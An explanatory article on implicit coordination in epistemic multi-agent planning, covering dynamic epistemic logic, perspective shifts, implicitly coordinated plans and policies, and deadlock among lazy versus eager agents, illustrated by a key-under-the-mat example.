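# Implicit coordination in multi-agent planning: how agents predict a partner's help without agreeing on a plan

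## Acting toward a shared goal without agreeing on a plan

In implicit coordination, several agents reach a joint goal, one they all share, without agreeing on a plan. The agents may be people, robots or programs. Each agent plans alone, but its plan can include steps for the others. It then has to predict whether they will take those steps, which depends on what they will know when their turn comes. Most of the theory belongs to automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that computes courses of action leading to a goal. It uses dynamic epistemic logic (DEL), which describes what agents know, including what they know about each other's knowledge, and how actions change that knowledge.

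In *Cooperative Epistemic Multi-Agent Planning for Implicit Coordination*, Engesser, Bolander and colleagues (2017) introduce the idea with an example about two friends. Anne is going on holiday and Bob would like to borrow her flat. Anne is happy to lend it, so they share the goal that Bob can get in when he arrives. Anne thinks of a plan in which she puts the key under the doormat and Bob takes it and unlocks the door. Every step is physically possible, and the last one leaves the door open. But Bob won't know the key is there when he arrives, so Anne can't count on him to take it. If she considers his perspective while planning, she notices this and adds a phone call to tell him where the key is after she hides it.

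The call makes the plan implicitly coordinated. Roughly, this means that each agent will know, when its turn comes, that its own step is possible and leaves the rest of the plan workable. Anne does not have to tell Bob what to do. Once he knows where the key is, he can work out that he should take it and open the door.

### Informing without agreeing

Anne and Bob coordinate without a central planner, through what each sees the other do and hears the other report, "never explicitly through agreeing or committing to a specific plan". Two agents could instead follow a plan made by someone else. *Better Eager Than Lazy* (Bolander, Engesser and colleagues, 2018) describes two robots on a map of four cells, where one has to step aside to let the other through. An outside observer could work out the whole sequence of moves and send it to the robots to execute. Agents could also negotiate, trading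 proposals until they commit to one. According to Engesser and colleagues, most earlier systems relied on some central coordinator and kept communication and negotiation separate from each agent's internal planning.

Agents can communicate while coordinating implicitly. A phone call is an action like any other, with an effect that Anne can calculate, and she includes it in her plan because the plan fails without it. Physical actions can also convey information. An agent that watches a partner move something may learn from the move what to do next.

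The kind of message matters. Baral, Bolander and colleagues (2017), in *Epistemic Planning*, the report of a research seminar, distinguish announcements, questions, requests and instructions. Anne's call is an announcement. Bolander (2017), in *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning*, gives a similar example in which nobody even asks a question. A father wants to collect a parcel but doesn't know which of two post offices has it. He phones an employee at the first and says only that he wants to have the parcel. The employee adopts this goal, knows that the parcel is at the other office and that the father can't fetch it without learning where it is, and so tells him. The household robot in Bolander (2015), *Epistemic Planning With Implicit Coordination*, likewise gets no instructions, but it knows that a man doesn't know where his hammer is and plans to tell him.

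In ordinary speech, informing someone is close to instructing them. Telling a man who wants to get in that "the key is under the mat" works much like inviting him to take it. The difference is that Bob derives his next step from the goal and what he now knows, so if he finds that a neighbour has left the door open, he can walk in without the key. The examples also depend on the agents knowing the goal. The father has to tell the employee what he wants, and Anne has to know that Bob wants to use the flat. The agents never agree on a plan, but each must already have the goal and be able to assume that the other has it.

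### Where the idea comes from

Bolander and colleagues cite Konolige and Nilsson's *Multiple-Agent Planning Systems* (1980) as an early example of interest in planning around other agents' plans. The paper describes a planning system for a world whose other inhabitants also have information, goals and plans. An agent in such a world has to reason about what the others believe and may do, as well as about objects and its own possible actions.

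DEL later provided a general way to compute how an action changes everyone's knowledge. In the tutorial slides *Epistemic Planning*, Bolander (2020) credits DEL's action models to Baltag, Moss and Solecki in 1998 and to van Ditmarsch and Kooi in 2008. Two groups then independently turned the logic into a framework for planning. In *Epistemic planning for single- and multi-agent systems*, Bolander and Andersen (2011) kept the classical planning model, in which actions lead from one state to the next until they reach a goal state, but let each state describe what all the agents know. They also proved that with several agents no algorithm can always tell whether a plan exists.

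The other group, Löwe, Pacuit and Witzel, had computer games in mind. In the stealth game *Thief*, a guard in effect believes either that the thief is there or that he isn't. In *Planning based on dynamic epistemic logic*, they wanted a guard who also acts on what he believes the thief believes. Their next paper, *DEL planning and some tractable cases* (2011), recorded which agent can bring about which event. For planning among several agents, though, it required one agent's own moves to lead to the goal whatever the others did in between, which they described as a worst case. They left to future work how an agent might anticipate the moves of others, including helpful ones.

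Engesser, Bolander, Mattmüller and Nebel, researchers at the University of Freiburg and the Technical University of Denmark, took up the cooperative side of that question. They presented their first paper on implicit coordination at a workshop of ICAPS, a conference on automated planning, and it appears in the *Proceedings of the 3rd Workshop on Distributed and Multi-Agent Planning* (2015). The 2017 paper with Anne and Bob is a revision with essentially the same technical content. Its main addition to the earlier frameworks is the perspective shift, in which the planner examines each step from the position of the agent who has to take it.

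### Worlds, links and knowledge

An exact check of Anne's plan starts when the key is already under the mat and Anne has not yet called. Two basic facts matter: m, that the key is under the mat, and h, that Bob holds the key. Bob does not hold the key yet and does not know whether it is under the mat, so there are two possible worlds, or complete ways things could be. The key is under the mat in world w, which is the actual world, but not in world v. A link for Bob joins w and v because nothing he has seen or heard lets him tell them apart. Anne has no such link because she put the key under the mat herself.

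Agent i knows a statement φ at a given world, written K_i φ, if φ is true at that world and at every world that a link for i joins to it. At w, Anne has only w to consider, and m is true there, so K_Anne m holds. Bob also has to consider v, where m is false, so K_Bob m does not hold. The same definition covers knowledge about knowledge. Anne knows that Bob doesn't know where the key is. Bob knows that Anne knows *whether* the key is under the mat, because he has to consider only w, where she knows that it is, and v, where she would know that it isn't.

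A statement is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. This means the statement is true at every world that can be reached from the actual one by following any agents' links for any number of steps. Bob's link leads from w to v, where the key is not under the mat, so it is not common knowledge at w that the key is there, though it is common knowledge that Anne knows whether it is.

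Finally, some worlds are designated, meaning that they may be the actual one from the standpoint of whoever is describing the situation. Worlds, links and designated worlds make up an epistemic state, and a statement is true in the state if it is true at all the designated worlds. In s, the state as it really is, only w is designated. A perspective shift to Bob gives s^Bob, the state as he sees it, by also designating every world that a link for Bob joins to a designated one. Both w and v are therefore designated in s^Bob. The statement m is true in s but not in s^Bob. In general, the statements that are true in s^Bob are exactly those that Bob knows in s. Anne has no links to follow, so s^Anne is the same as s.

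Links of this kind run both ways, and every world is linked to itself, so whatever an agent knows is true and the links cannot represent a false belief. If Bob wrongly felt sure that Anne had taken the key with her, the actual world would not be among those he considers possible, and the model would need one-way arrows. Löwe and colleagues use such arrows to model two players at a locked door. One knows the code, the other secretly learns it, and the first still believes that the second doesn't know it. They point out that if the first player then discovers the truth, the usual update leaves that player with no possible worlds, so the logic needs an extra mechanism for revising beliefs. The Anne and Bob example avoids this problem because Bob is merely uncertain.

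### Bob tries to take the key

In classical planning, an action has a precondition, which must be true for the action to happen, and a postcondition, which lists what the action makes true or false. In DEL, such a pair is a single event, one thing that might happen. An event model is a collection of events, with links between those an agent can't tell apart. An action is an event model in which some events are designated as possible outcomes.

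Engesser and colleagues give the action *try-take*, Bob's attempt to take the key, two events:

- Event e has the precondition m. Its postcondition makes h true and m false: Bob finds the key, and afterwards he holds it and it is no longer under the mat.
- Event f has the precondition that m is false, and it changes nothing: Bob lifts the mat and there is no key.

Anne has a link between e and f because she is away and won't see how the attempt goes. Bob has no such link, since he will find out on the spot. Both events are designated.

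An action is applicable in a state if every designated world has at least one designated event whose precondition is true there. In s the only designated world is w, and e can happen at w, so *try-take* is applicable. It is also applicable in s^Bob, because e can happen at w and f can happen at v. A plain action *take*, with e as its only event, would be applicable in s but not in s^Bob, because e can't happen at v. In a similar example from Bolander's 2020 slides, a cube lies in the first of two boxes, and a robot knows which box but a human doesn't. Picking up the cube from the first box is applicable in the actual situation but not from the human's perspective.

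The product update computes the state after the action by pairing worlds with events. It has four rules:

1. Keep a pair of a world and an event if the event's precondition is true at that world.
2. Set the basic facts as the event's postcondition requires, and carry the others over from the old world.
3. Link two pairs for an agent exactly when the agent can tell apart neither the two worlds nor the two events.
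4. Designate a pair if both its world and its event were designated.

With two worlds and two events there are four pairs to check.

| World and event | Can it happen? | Result | Designated when starting from s | Designated when starting from s^Bob |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| w with e (key there, Bob finds it) | yes | Bob holds the key | yes | yes |
| w with f (key there, Bob finds nothing) | no | | | |
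| v with e (no key, Bob finds it) | no | | | |
| v with f (no key, Bob finds nothing) | yes | Bob has no key | no | yes |

Two pairs remain, with no link between them. The third rule links them for an agent only if the agent can tell neither the worlds nor the events apart. Bob couldn't tell w from v, but he can tell e from f, so he doesn't meet this condition. Anne doesn't either, because she could tell w from v, even though she can't tell e from f.

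Starting from s, the only designated result is the pair (w, e), where Bob holds the key. So h is true after the update, and the attempt is sure to succeed. Since no links remain, h is also common knowledge. Anne is far away and hasn't seen anything, but she knows that Bob has the key because she knew where it was and knows that he tried.

When the calculation starts from s^Bob, both surviving pairs are designated, and in one of them Bob has no key. So h is not true in the updated state, and as far as Bob can tell, the attempt may fail. The two calculations have the same action and the same surviving worlds, and differ only in which of those worlds count as possible outcomes.

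Bob has to perform *try-take*, but he can't establish that it leads to the goal. Anne's own view of the situation is s, so she knows that *try-take* will work. She could easily rely on her own knowledge instead of Bob's and wrongly conclude that she has nothing more to do.

That reasoning depends on Engesser and colleagues' assumption that Bob does strong planning, which means that he accepts only plans that are guaranteed to reach the goal. A real visitor at a locked door might well lift the mat anyway, because it takes little effort. Planning researchers would call this a weak plan, meaning one that may succeed but is not guaranteed to. Requiring a strong plan makes more sense when a failed attempt would cause serious trouble. If Bob is going to cross the country with his luggage and has nowhere else to stay, Anne should not leave him to guess.

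### Uncertain while planning, certain while acting

In the second calculation, Bob is uncertain about the result of his attempt only in advance. The two designated outcomes are not linked, so he will know which one he is in once he has lifted the mat. Bolander calls this plan-time uncertainty, which disappears when the agent carries out the plan. Before the attempt, the same two possibilities were linked for Bob, and standing at the door would not have told him which was actual. This is run-time uncertainty, which remains while the agent acts.

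Bolander uses the example of a father collecting a parcel to explain why a planner needs both designated worlds and indistinguishability links. Suppose the father has nobody to phone. He can go to the first post office, try to collect the parcel, go to the second, try again, then go home and wrap it. After the first journey, the parcel could be at either office, and he can't tell which. After the first attempt there are still two possibilities, but by then he will know which is actual. An older planning method represents an agent's uncertainty only as a set of possible situations, called a belief state, so it represents both moments as a set with two members. In DEL, the attempt removes the link between the two designated worlds but leaves both worlds in place.

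The usual remedy in planning was to fix in advance which situations an agent can distinguish. Bolander shows a case where this fails. Suppose the parcel is at the second office, and the father visits the first, finds nothing and goes home. Every physical fact is the same as at the start, but he now knows where the parcel is. A fixed list of distinguishable situations can't express this change in his information.

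The distinction also makes plans shorter. The fixed sequence takes six actions. A father who knows he will find out at the first counter whether the parcel is there can plan a branch. If it is there, he goes straight home and finishes in four actions. Bob could also plan a branch if he had another way in when he found nothing under the mat. In the example he has none, so foreseeing that he will soon know the answer does not guarantee success.

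Actions can add links as well as remove them. Bolander and Andersen model a well-known story from psychology in which Sally leaves the room and Ann may then move a marble from a basket to a box. Ann's action has two events, moving the marble and leaving it, which are linked for Sally because she isn't there to see which one happens. At first there is one world, with the marble in the basket. The update turns it into two worlds and links them for Sally. Anne hides the key in the same way. If everybody knows at first that there is no key under the mat, and Anne may put one there unseen, the product update yields the two worlds w and v with a link for Bob between them. Anne's own first step therefore creates the uncertainty for Bob that the rest of her plan has to remove.

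### What the call changes

Anne resolves Bob's uncertainty with an announcement. Engesser and colleagues model it as a single event with the precondition m and no effect on the physical facts. Applying this event to the two worlds leaves only w, because m is false at v. The state as Bob sees it is now the same as the actual state, so *try-take* is guaranteed to succeed from his perspective too.

The call only removes v. It doesn't refer to lifting the mat or unlocking the door, and it doesn't commit Bob to anything. In the formal model, this is the only difference between informing him and making a plan with him. The idea has to come from Anne because Bob still considers v possible before the call. At v, nobody could truthfully announce that the key is under the mat, so he can't plan on hearing it.

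Telling a partner something is often one of several ways to help. In Bolander's example with the cube, the robot can also take the cube out of the box and hand it over. If talking takes less effort than moving things, the only optimal plan is for the robot to say which box the cube is in and let the human pick it up.

The model of the call assumes that Bob hears it and that both of them know he does. A text message is less reliable. Bolander's slides illustrate this problem with an old puzzle about two generals who win only if they attack at the same moment, and who communicate by a messenger who may never arrive. General a sends general b a plan to attack at dawn. If the messenger gets through, b knows the plan, but a doesn't know that b knows. If b's reply also gets through, a knows that b knows, but b doesn't know that the reply arrived. Each successful trip adds one more layer of "everybody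 knows that everybody knows", but no number of trips makes the plan common knowledge. Anne doesn't need common knowledge to rely on Bob. Only Bob has to know where the key is, and Anne has to know that he knows. If she tells him by text, a single reply from him is enough.

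## Planning from the partner's point of view

Anne considered what Bob would know at the door and noticed that her plan needed a phone call. Longer plans can need several such checks, one inside another. For example, if Anne has to act again after Bob, she must consider what he will know about what she will know. Engesser and colleagues handle nested checks by repeating the perspective shift.

### One view inside another

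A statement is true in s^Bob exactly when Bob knows it in s. If a planner shifts to Anne's point of view and then to Bob's, the result is (s^Anne)^Bob. Applying the rule twice shows that a statement is true in this state exactly when Anne knows in s that Bob knows it.

The order of the shifts matters. Suppose Anne texts Bob instead of calling him, and the text arrives, but she can't tell whether it did. There are now three worlds:

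- In the actual world, the key is under the mat and Bob has read the text.
- In the lost-text world, the key is there but the text never arrived. A link for Anne joins this world to the actual one.
- In the no-key world, there is no key and no text. A link for Bob joins it to the lost-text world, because in both he has heard nothing.

From the actual world, shifting to Anne's perspective adds the lost-text world, and then shifting to Bob's adds the no-key world. The key is missing in one of the designated worlds, so Anne doesn't know that Bob knows where it is. In the opposite order, shifting to Bob's perspective adds nothing because he has read the text, and then shifting to Anne's adds only the lost-text world. The key is under the mat in both designated worlds, so Bob knows that Anne knows where it is. Bolander uses the same three worlds for the two generals problem, with a planned attack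 in place of the key.

Calculating (s^i)^j gives what i knows about what j knows, although *DEL-based Epistemic Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Bolander, Dissing and Herrmann, 2021) describes it as what j knows about what i knows. Anne therefore needs (s^Anne)^Bob when she plans a step for Bob. In the original example, she has no uncertainty of her own, so this is the same state as s^Bob.

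### Ordinary plans and implicitly coordinated plans

A planning task consists of an initial state, a goal, a finite set of actions and an owner for each action, who is the only agent who can perform it. If Anne and Bob can both open the door, the task contains two copies of that action, one for each agent.

In ordinary planning, a sequence of actions is a plan if each action is applicable in the state that the earlier ones produce and the goal is true at the end. Engesser and colleagues write ((a))φ to mean that action a is applicable and that φ is true after every possible outcome of a. A sequence a1, a2, ..., an is then an ordinary plan if this formula is true in the initial state:

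((a1)) ((a2)) ... ((an)) goal

The owners don't appear in it, so *try-take* alone is an ordinary plan in s, and also in s^Anne, even though Bob can't know that it will work.

To bring the owners in, Engesser and colleagues imposed two conditions on implicitly coordinated plans. The empty plan is implicitly coordinated exactly when the goal is already true. A plan that begins with a1 is implicitly coordinated exactly when the owner of a1 knows that a1 is applicable and that it leads to a state where the rest of the plan is implicitly coordinated. If Y(plan) stands for the formula that must be true, the conditions are:

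- Y(empty plan) = goal
- Y(a1, a2, ..., an) = K_owner(a1) ((a1)) Y(a2, ..., an)

These determine the formula completely. For a plan with one action, the remainder is empty, so Y is K_owner(a1) ((a1)) goal. For two actions, the formula for the second takes the place of the goal, which gives K_owner(a1) ((a1)) K_owner(a2) ((a2)) goal. Continuing in this way gives the general definition:

K_owner(a1) ((a1)) K_owner(a2) ((a2)) ... K_owner(an) ((an)) goal

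Bolander (2024), in *Implicit coordination for epistemic planning and human-robot collaboration*, still uses this definition.

The formula for Anne's plan to call Bob and let him look under the mat is K_Anne ((announce)) K_Bob ((try-take)) h, where h again means that Bob holds the key. The plan passes because Anne knows that she can truthfully make the announcement, and that Bob will then know that *try-take* is applicable and makes h true.

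The position of K_Bob matters. Without K_Bob, the formula would be K_Anne ((announce)) ((try-take)) h, which only requires Anne to know that the two steps work. A plan in which she called Bob and talked only about the weather would also satisfy that requirement. Putting K_Bob at the beginning would be too strict. K_Bob ((announce)) ((try-take)) h is false because, before the call, Bob thinks there may be no key to announce. The correct formula requires Anne to know now that Bob will know, when his turn comes, that his step will work.

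The unreliable text fails this test. When Anne plans to send it, she has to allow for it getting lost, in which case Bob would still think there might be nothing under the mat. Even if the text does arrive, she couldn't have known in advance that it would be enough.

### How deep the nesting goes

The formula gains one K for every action. Suppose that after Bob unlocks the door, Anne has to switch off the alarm remotely. In that case, she has to know that Bob will know that she will know that switching it off completes the task.

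Consecutive actions by the same agent don't make the reasoning deeper, though. Once the planner has shifted to Anne's perspective and applied one of her actions, the resulting state already contains every possibility she considers open, so shifting to her again adds nothing. Her full plan has four actions (hide the key, call, take the key, unlock the door) but only two levels of knowledge, since the acting agent changes only once. A plan that passes back and forth between two people ten times is much harder to reason about than a twenty-step plan in which each person takes all their steps in a row.

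The definition can also be used to search for plans. At each step, the program shifts the state to the point of view of a candidate action's owner, checks that the action is applicable in the shifted state, and applies it. This replaces the ordinary product update, s ⊗ a, with s^owner(a) ⊗ a. The program never shifts back, so every possibility added for one agent stays in the calculation until an action rules it out. A later shift to Anne therefore gives her view as Bob would have to consider it, which is what the nested formula requires.

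### A letter among three agents

In another example from Engesser and colleagues, agent 1 has a letter for agent 3 but can exchange letters only with agent 2, who can also exchange letters with agent 3. At first, agents 2 and 3 know only that the letter is for one of them. Everyone sees the letter change hands, but only the receiver can read the name on the envelope. The goal is for the addressee to have the letter.

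Agent 1 could hand the letter to agent 2, who would then hand it to agent 3. Agent 1 knows the letter is for agent 3, so it considers only the world where that is true. After the first handover, agent 2 will have read the name and know that passing the letter on completes the task. This sequence is therefore an implicitly coordinated plan for agent 1.

Agent 2 can't yet rely on the sequence, because the letter might be its own. In that world, the second handover would take the letter away from its addressee. Agent 3 considers the same two worlds and can't rely on the sequence either. Once agent 2 holds the envelope, it can find the remaining step for itself. Agent 1 can foresee this at the start, so it doesn't need to give agent 2 any instructions.

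After the first handover, agent 3 still can't tell whether the letter has arrived or has one more step to go. It doesn't need to know, because it has no action in the plan, and only the agent who takes a step needs to know that the step will work.

### Plans that branch

Agents 2 and 3 can do better than wait, even though no single sequence suits both of the worlds they consider. They can plan for agent 2 to read the envelope and act accordingly. A policy expresses this by assigning actions to states:

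| Holder of the letter | Addressee | What happens next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 1 hands it to agent 2 |
| Agent 1 | Agent 3 | Agent 1 hands it to agent 2 |
| Agent 2 | Agent 2 | Nothing: the goal is reached |
| Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 2 hands it to agent 3 |

Agent 2 doesn't yet know which row it will end up in, but it knows it will find out before it has to choose. Agent 3 can rely on the same policy because it starts with the same two possibilities and knows that agent 2 will read the name.

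Branching can also replace communication. In a version of the key example from *Epistemic Planning Tutorial* (Bolander, Engesser and colleagues, 2020), Bob knows that the key is either under the mat or in the flowerbed. If he can look before he reaches for it, Anne can hide the key without calling him. Her policy has him look and then take the key from wherever it is.

Engesser and colleagues also made a harder version of the letter task that requires branching. An agent holding the letter can check whether it is the addressee, but if it isn't, it doesn't learn who is. It may pass the letter on only if the letter is for someone else. The agents therefore follow a policy in which the holder checks and, if necessary, passes the letter to a neighbour. In the worst case, the letter goes to every agent. The others also learn from each handover that the previous holder is not the addressee, because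 an agent cannot pass on its own letter.

### Rules for a policy

A policy assigns a set of actions to each state with a single actual world. Engesser and colleagues place three requirements on it:

- **Knowledge of preconditions:** an agent's action must be applicable in the state as that agent sees it.
- **One action per agent:** the policy can give each agent at most one action in any state.
- **Uniformity:** if an agent sees two states as the same, the policy must give it the same action in both.

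A uniform policy can't make an agent's action depend on information the agent doesn't have. If Bob can't tell whether there is a key under the mat, the policy can't have him lift the mat only when there is one. Engesser and colleagues proved that a uniform policy is equivalent to a set of policies, one per agent, each based only on what that agent can see.

A policy may still give actions to *several* agents in the same state, and Bolander and colleagues explain in the 2018 paper why this is sometimes necessary. Suppose Anne and Bob need a ladder, and each has one but thinks the other may not. A policy that works in all these possible worlds must have Anne fetch her ladder when only she has one, and Bob fetch his when only he does. Neither can tell that case from the actual one, where both have ladders, so by uniformity the policy has both fetch a ladder. The rules don't determine who goes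 first, so the policy has to succeed either way.

### Outcomes that only the agent considers possible

To check a policy, a planner follows each action to the states that might come next, called its successors. Engesser and colleagues define two kinds. The *centralized* successors are the possible results of the action in the actual state. The *perspective-sensitive* successors are the possible results in the state as the action's owner sees it.

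For example, before Anne calls, *try-take* has one centralized successor and two perspective-sensitive ones, as calculated earlier. The perspective-sensitive definition includes every outcome that the centralized one does, because an agent whose knowledge is true always considers the actual world possible.

A strong policy must be finite and provide an action in every starting state and every successor, unless the goal is already true there. Engesser and colleagues call a strong policy implicitly coordinated if its successors are perspective-sensitive. A policy that has Bob look for a key before the call fails this test because one successor is a state where he has found nothing and no available action will get him a key.

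The two definitions of a successor give different answers only if the planner examines just the states that can really occur. By uniformity, a policy that has Bob look under the mat when the key is there must also have him look when it isn't, so a planner that examines *every* state in the policy will discover the failure even with centralized successors. In the 2018 version, Bolander and colleagues no longer use perspective-sensitive successors to define a strong policy. They require every run from every state in the policy to reach the goal, which together with uniformity gives the same protection.

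They also call a strong policy *i-strong* if it covers every starting state agent i considers possible. Agent i then knows that following the policy will work. The full letter policy in the table is i-strong for all three agents. If it covered only the cases where the letter is for agent 3, it would be i-strong for agent 1 but not for the others.

The 2017 definition also had a flaw, which Engesser and colleagues acknowledged and left for later work. Each product update renames the worlds, so a policy could treat two states differently even when every statement had the same truth value in both. After Anne's call, for instance, Bob's policy could be to wait for her to call again before looking under the mat. The second call would tell him nothing, but it would produce a new state. In the 2021 paper, Bolander and colleagues fix this by reducing each state to a unique standard form and assigning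 actions to those forms. The state would then have the same form after each call, so Bob would keep waiting forever, and his policy no longer counts as a solution.

### Why there is always someone who can continue

Engesser and colleagues proved that if agents following an implicitly coordinated policy have not yet reached the goal, at least one of them has an action in the policy and could adopt the whole policy based only on its own view of the current state.

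The proof uses the requirements directly:

1. The policy covers every state that the agents can reach before the goal, so it provides an action in the current one. Let agent i be the owner of that action.
2. Agent i may be unable to tell the current state from several others. By uniformity, the policy gives it the same action in all of them.
3. The policy therefore covers every state that i considers possible. It is still finite, and it still provides an action or reaches the goal after every step.
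4. These are the conditions for an implicitly coordinated policy that starts from i's own view.

The same argument applies after each later action until the goal is reached. In the letter example, agent 1 can find the policy at the start, and agent 2 can find the rest after the first handover. In the apartment example, only Anne has a working plan before the call, and Bob has one afterwards.

The theorem means that when the plan depends on an agent's next step, that agent has enough information to see why taking it would work. Other agents may not have a policy at that point. Bob has none before the call, but he doesn't need one as long as Anne is the one who has to act. The policy Bob finds later may also differ from Anne's.

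This is a demanding standard for teamwork because each agent must know that its action leads all the way to the goal. A builder who follows a drawing without understanding the rest of the project would not meet it. The model in *Collective Counterfactual Planning* (Amornbunchornvej, 2026) is more permissive. Its agents may carry out steps whose purpose they can't see, provided they understand the steps well enough to consent to them.

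### What the agents have to have in common

The theory assumes that all the agents have the same goal, and they should be able to tell when they have reached it. Bolander and colleagues (2021) give the example of a robot helping a woman look for her glasses. It plans to find them and tell her where they are. If she finds them first, a robot that doesn't consider her perspective might announce that they are in her hands. The 2021 version therefore requires it to be common knowledge, when the task ends, that the goal has been reached. Otherwise an agent might keep working after someone else has finished. An agent that knows the task is complete can tell the others if the task includes an action for announcing it.

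The original letter task doesn't require this. If the letter is for agent 2, the first handover completes the task, but agent 3 can't tell. In a version with a common-knowledge goal, agent 2 would have to inform the others.

Another assumption is that the agents reason perfectly. In a model made of worlds and links, an agent knows everything that is true in all the worlds it considers possible, however hard that would be to work out. If Anne told Bob that the key was under the mat unless 1,517 was a prime number, then in the model Bob would know where the key was, because 1,517 is 37 times 41. A real person might need time to work that out. Finding a policy can also be hard, and Bolander and Andersen's undecidability result means that no program can always determine whether a plan exists. When the theorem implies that an agent "can" find a policy, this means that the policy exists from the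 agent's point of view, regardless of how long the search would take.

The agents must also be able to represent the relevant facts. Being unable to represent a fact is a different problem from not knowing it. Bob may not know where the key is, but he understands what it would mean for it to be under the mat, so Anne can tell him. Amornbunchornvej studies agents that can't represent whole dimensions of a task. In one example, one agent tracks only horizontal position and another only vertical position. At first, the second agent sees nothing to do because the height is already right. The first agent's move corrects the horizontal position but disturbs the height, and only then can the second agent see a useful next step.

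The agents' knowledge must also be true, so false beliefs need a different model. Pieper, Engesser and Nebel (2025) consider planning with both knowledge and belief in *Towards Implicit Coordination Planning with Knowledge and Belief*.

Finally, each action has one owner, and the agents act one at a time, in no fixed order. Two people lifting a heavy table together would need a joint action, which the theory doesn't include. Anne and Bob don't need one because one person can hide a key, make a call or unlock a door alone.

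### Knowing that an action helps and choosing to do it

Even if all these assumptions hold, Anne can't conclude from K_Bob ((try-take)) h that Bob will look under the mat. The formula only means that he knows he would get the key if he tried. The 2020 tutorial states that an implicitly coordinated plan does not imply that the other agents "actually intend to do what I expect them to do".

Suppose Bob also knows that a neighbour has a spare key. Anne's plan still passes the test, and so does a plan in which he rings the neighbour's bell. If she only cares that he gets in, she doesn't need to know which he will choose. But if she plans to ask him to leave the key under the mat for the next guest, his choice matters, because he may never have picked it up.

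In the theorem, Bob only has to be *able* to find a plan that works and includes an action for him. He doesn't have to recognise Anne's plan, and he may continue with one of his own. The theorem therefore supports a weaker claim than Amornbunchornvej's description of implicit coordination as planning on the assumption that another agent will "recognize and continue the plan".

To predict what Bob will actually do, Anne must also assume that he will look for a plan, that he will carry out the one he finds, and that every plan he could find has him take the same next step. The last assumption holds in the simplest version of the example. After the call, the only possible actions are another call, which would change nothing, and looking under the mat. Under the 2021 definition, every successful policy must have Bob look under the mat, so he will do it if he wants the key and plans competently.

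With the neighbour's spare key added, Anne can no longer be certain of her partner's next step, but this doesn't affect whether her plan is implicitly coordinated. To be certain, she would have to check every policy he might adopt, whereas the nested formula requires checking only one plan. Engesser and colleagues recognised that agents who plan separately can end up with incompatible plans and have to replan. When either of two agents could finish the task, each may choose a policy that leaves the work to the other.

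## Lazy and eager agents

In their 2018 paper *Better Eager Than Lazy?*, Bolander and colleagues sorted agents by how they choose among policies that work and asked which types always reach the goal together.

### One policy for each agent

A policy profile contains one policy for each agent. Each policy can include actions for all agents, but an agent carries out only the actions that its own policy assigns to it. If Anne's policy has Bob open the door, Bob does so only if his own policy also assigns him that action.

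The agents act asynchronously. In each state, one agent that has an action of its own to perform acts next, the state changes immediately, and all the agents consult their policies again. *Implicitly Coordinated Multi-Agent Path Finding under Destination Uncertainty* (Nebel, Bolander and colleagues, 2019) compares this to the board game *Magic Maze*, in which the fastest player makes the move. A run ends when no agent has an action of its own to perform, and it succeeds if the goal is true in the last state.

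Partners can make moves that an agent did not plan for, and its policy may not cover the resulting state. Bolander and colleagues avoid this by giving each agent a *maximal* i-strong policy. Such a policy must work from every state reachable by any sequence of possible actions from any state that agent i initially considers possible. The only exceptions are states from which no strong policy exists.

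If all the agents have maximal policies, no run reaches an unfinished state that one of the policies fails to cover. Whoever acts is following a strong policy, so the new state either satisfies the goal or still has a strong policy leading from it. In the second case, every agent's maximal policy covers the new state.

Engesser, Mattmüller and colleagues, in *Token-based Execution Semantics for Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning*, point out that the number of states a maximal policy must cover can be huge. They also note that assuming agents have maximal policies excludes tasks in which only one agent has a working policy at the start. Anne's key is one such task. The alternative is to replan after each surprise, as Nebel and colleagues have their agents do. Some of these agents are "conservative", meaning that they begin every new plan with the moves already made.

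### Preferring and avoiding one's own actions

An agent type is a rule that turns any planning task into a policy, and the policy must be i-strong whenever an i-strong policy exists. Types differ in which of the working policies they pick. Bolander and colleagues define two kinds of preference:

- An agent has a preference *for* a set of actions if its policy uses one of them in every state it covers, except where no i-strong policy does.
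- An agent has a preference *against* a set of actions if its policy uses none of them in any state it covers, except where every i-strong policy does.

A lazy agent has a preference against its own actions. A naively eager agent has a preference for them.

Laziness is defined as a preference against one's own actions because a preference for other people's actions would not stop an agent from acting. In the example with the two ladders, Anne could satisfy a preference for Bob's actions with a policy in which both she and Bob fetch a ladder.

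### Two lazy people and a door

In an example from the 2020 tutorial by Bolander and colleagues, someone knocks, and Anne and Bob both want the door open. Either of them can open it in one action. A lazy Anne adopts the policy that Bob opens the door, and a lazy Bob adopts the policy that Anne does. Each policy is strong, because it would work if both of them followed it. But each agent follows a policy that assigns the action to the other, so neither acts and the door stays closed.

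Formally, a deadlock is a state where the goal is not yet true, at least one agent's policy covers the state, and no agent's own policy assigns that agent an action. The second condition separates deadlocks from dead ends, where no agent's policy covers the state.

Bolander and colleagues conclude that in some solvable tasks, every run by lazy agents ends in deadlock. Laziness causes this problem only when there is a choice about who does the work. If Bob is in the bath and can't get to the door, every working policy has Anne open it, so even a lazy Anne gets up.

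### Naively eager agents never deadlock

If Anne and Bob are both naively eager, each plans to open the door, and whoever gets there first completes the task. Bolander and colleagues prove that naively eager agents with maximal policies cannot deadlock in any task. The proof assumes a deadlock and derives a contradiction:

1. In a deadlock, at least one policy covers the state. Suppose it is Anne's. Her policy has to lead to the goal, so it gives somebody an action now. That can't be Anne, because then she would act. Suppose it is Bob.
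2. Anne's policy is strong, so by the theorem in the previous section Bob could adopt it from his own view of the state. There is therefore a policy that Bob can know to work and that has him act now.
3. Bob's own policy is maximal, so it covers this state too. Since he is naively eager, it has him act whenever a policy he can know to work allows it.
4. Bob therefore acts, and the state was not a deadlock.

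This argument only requires Bob to be eager. One eager agent is enough when there are two agents, because the proof can start from the lazy agent's policy, but with three agents, two lazy ones could still wait for each other.

### The chess piece that never arrives

Avoiding deadlock is not enough for success. In the paper's main example, a chess piece stands on the middle cell of a row of five, and the goal is to get it to either end. One agent, Lisa, can only move it left, and the other, Ralph, can only move it right, one cell at a time. The names come from Nebel and Mattmüller's (2019) lecture slides, *Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, which use a lever instead of a chess piece.

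Both agents can see everything. Moving left can reach the goal from every cell between the ends, so a naively eager Lisa plans to move left from all of them, even from cell 4, where she needs three moves and Ralph needs only one. Ralph plans to move right from all of them. Either policy would reach the goal if both agents followed it. But if each agent follows their own, they can move the piece back and forth between cells 3 and 2 forever.

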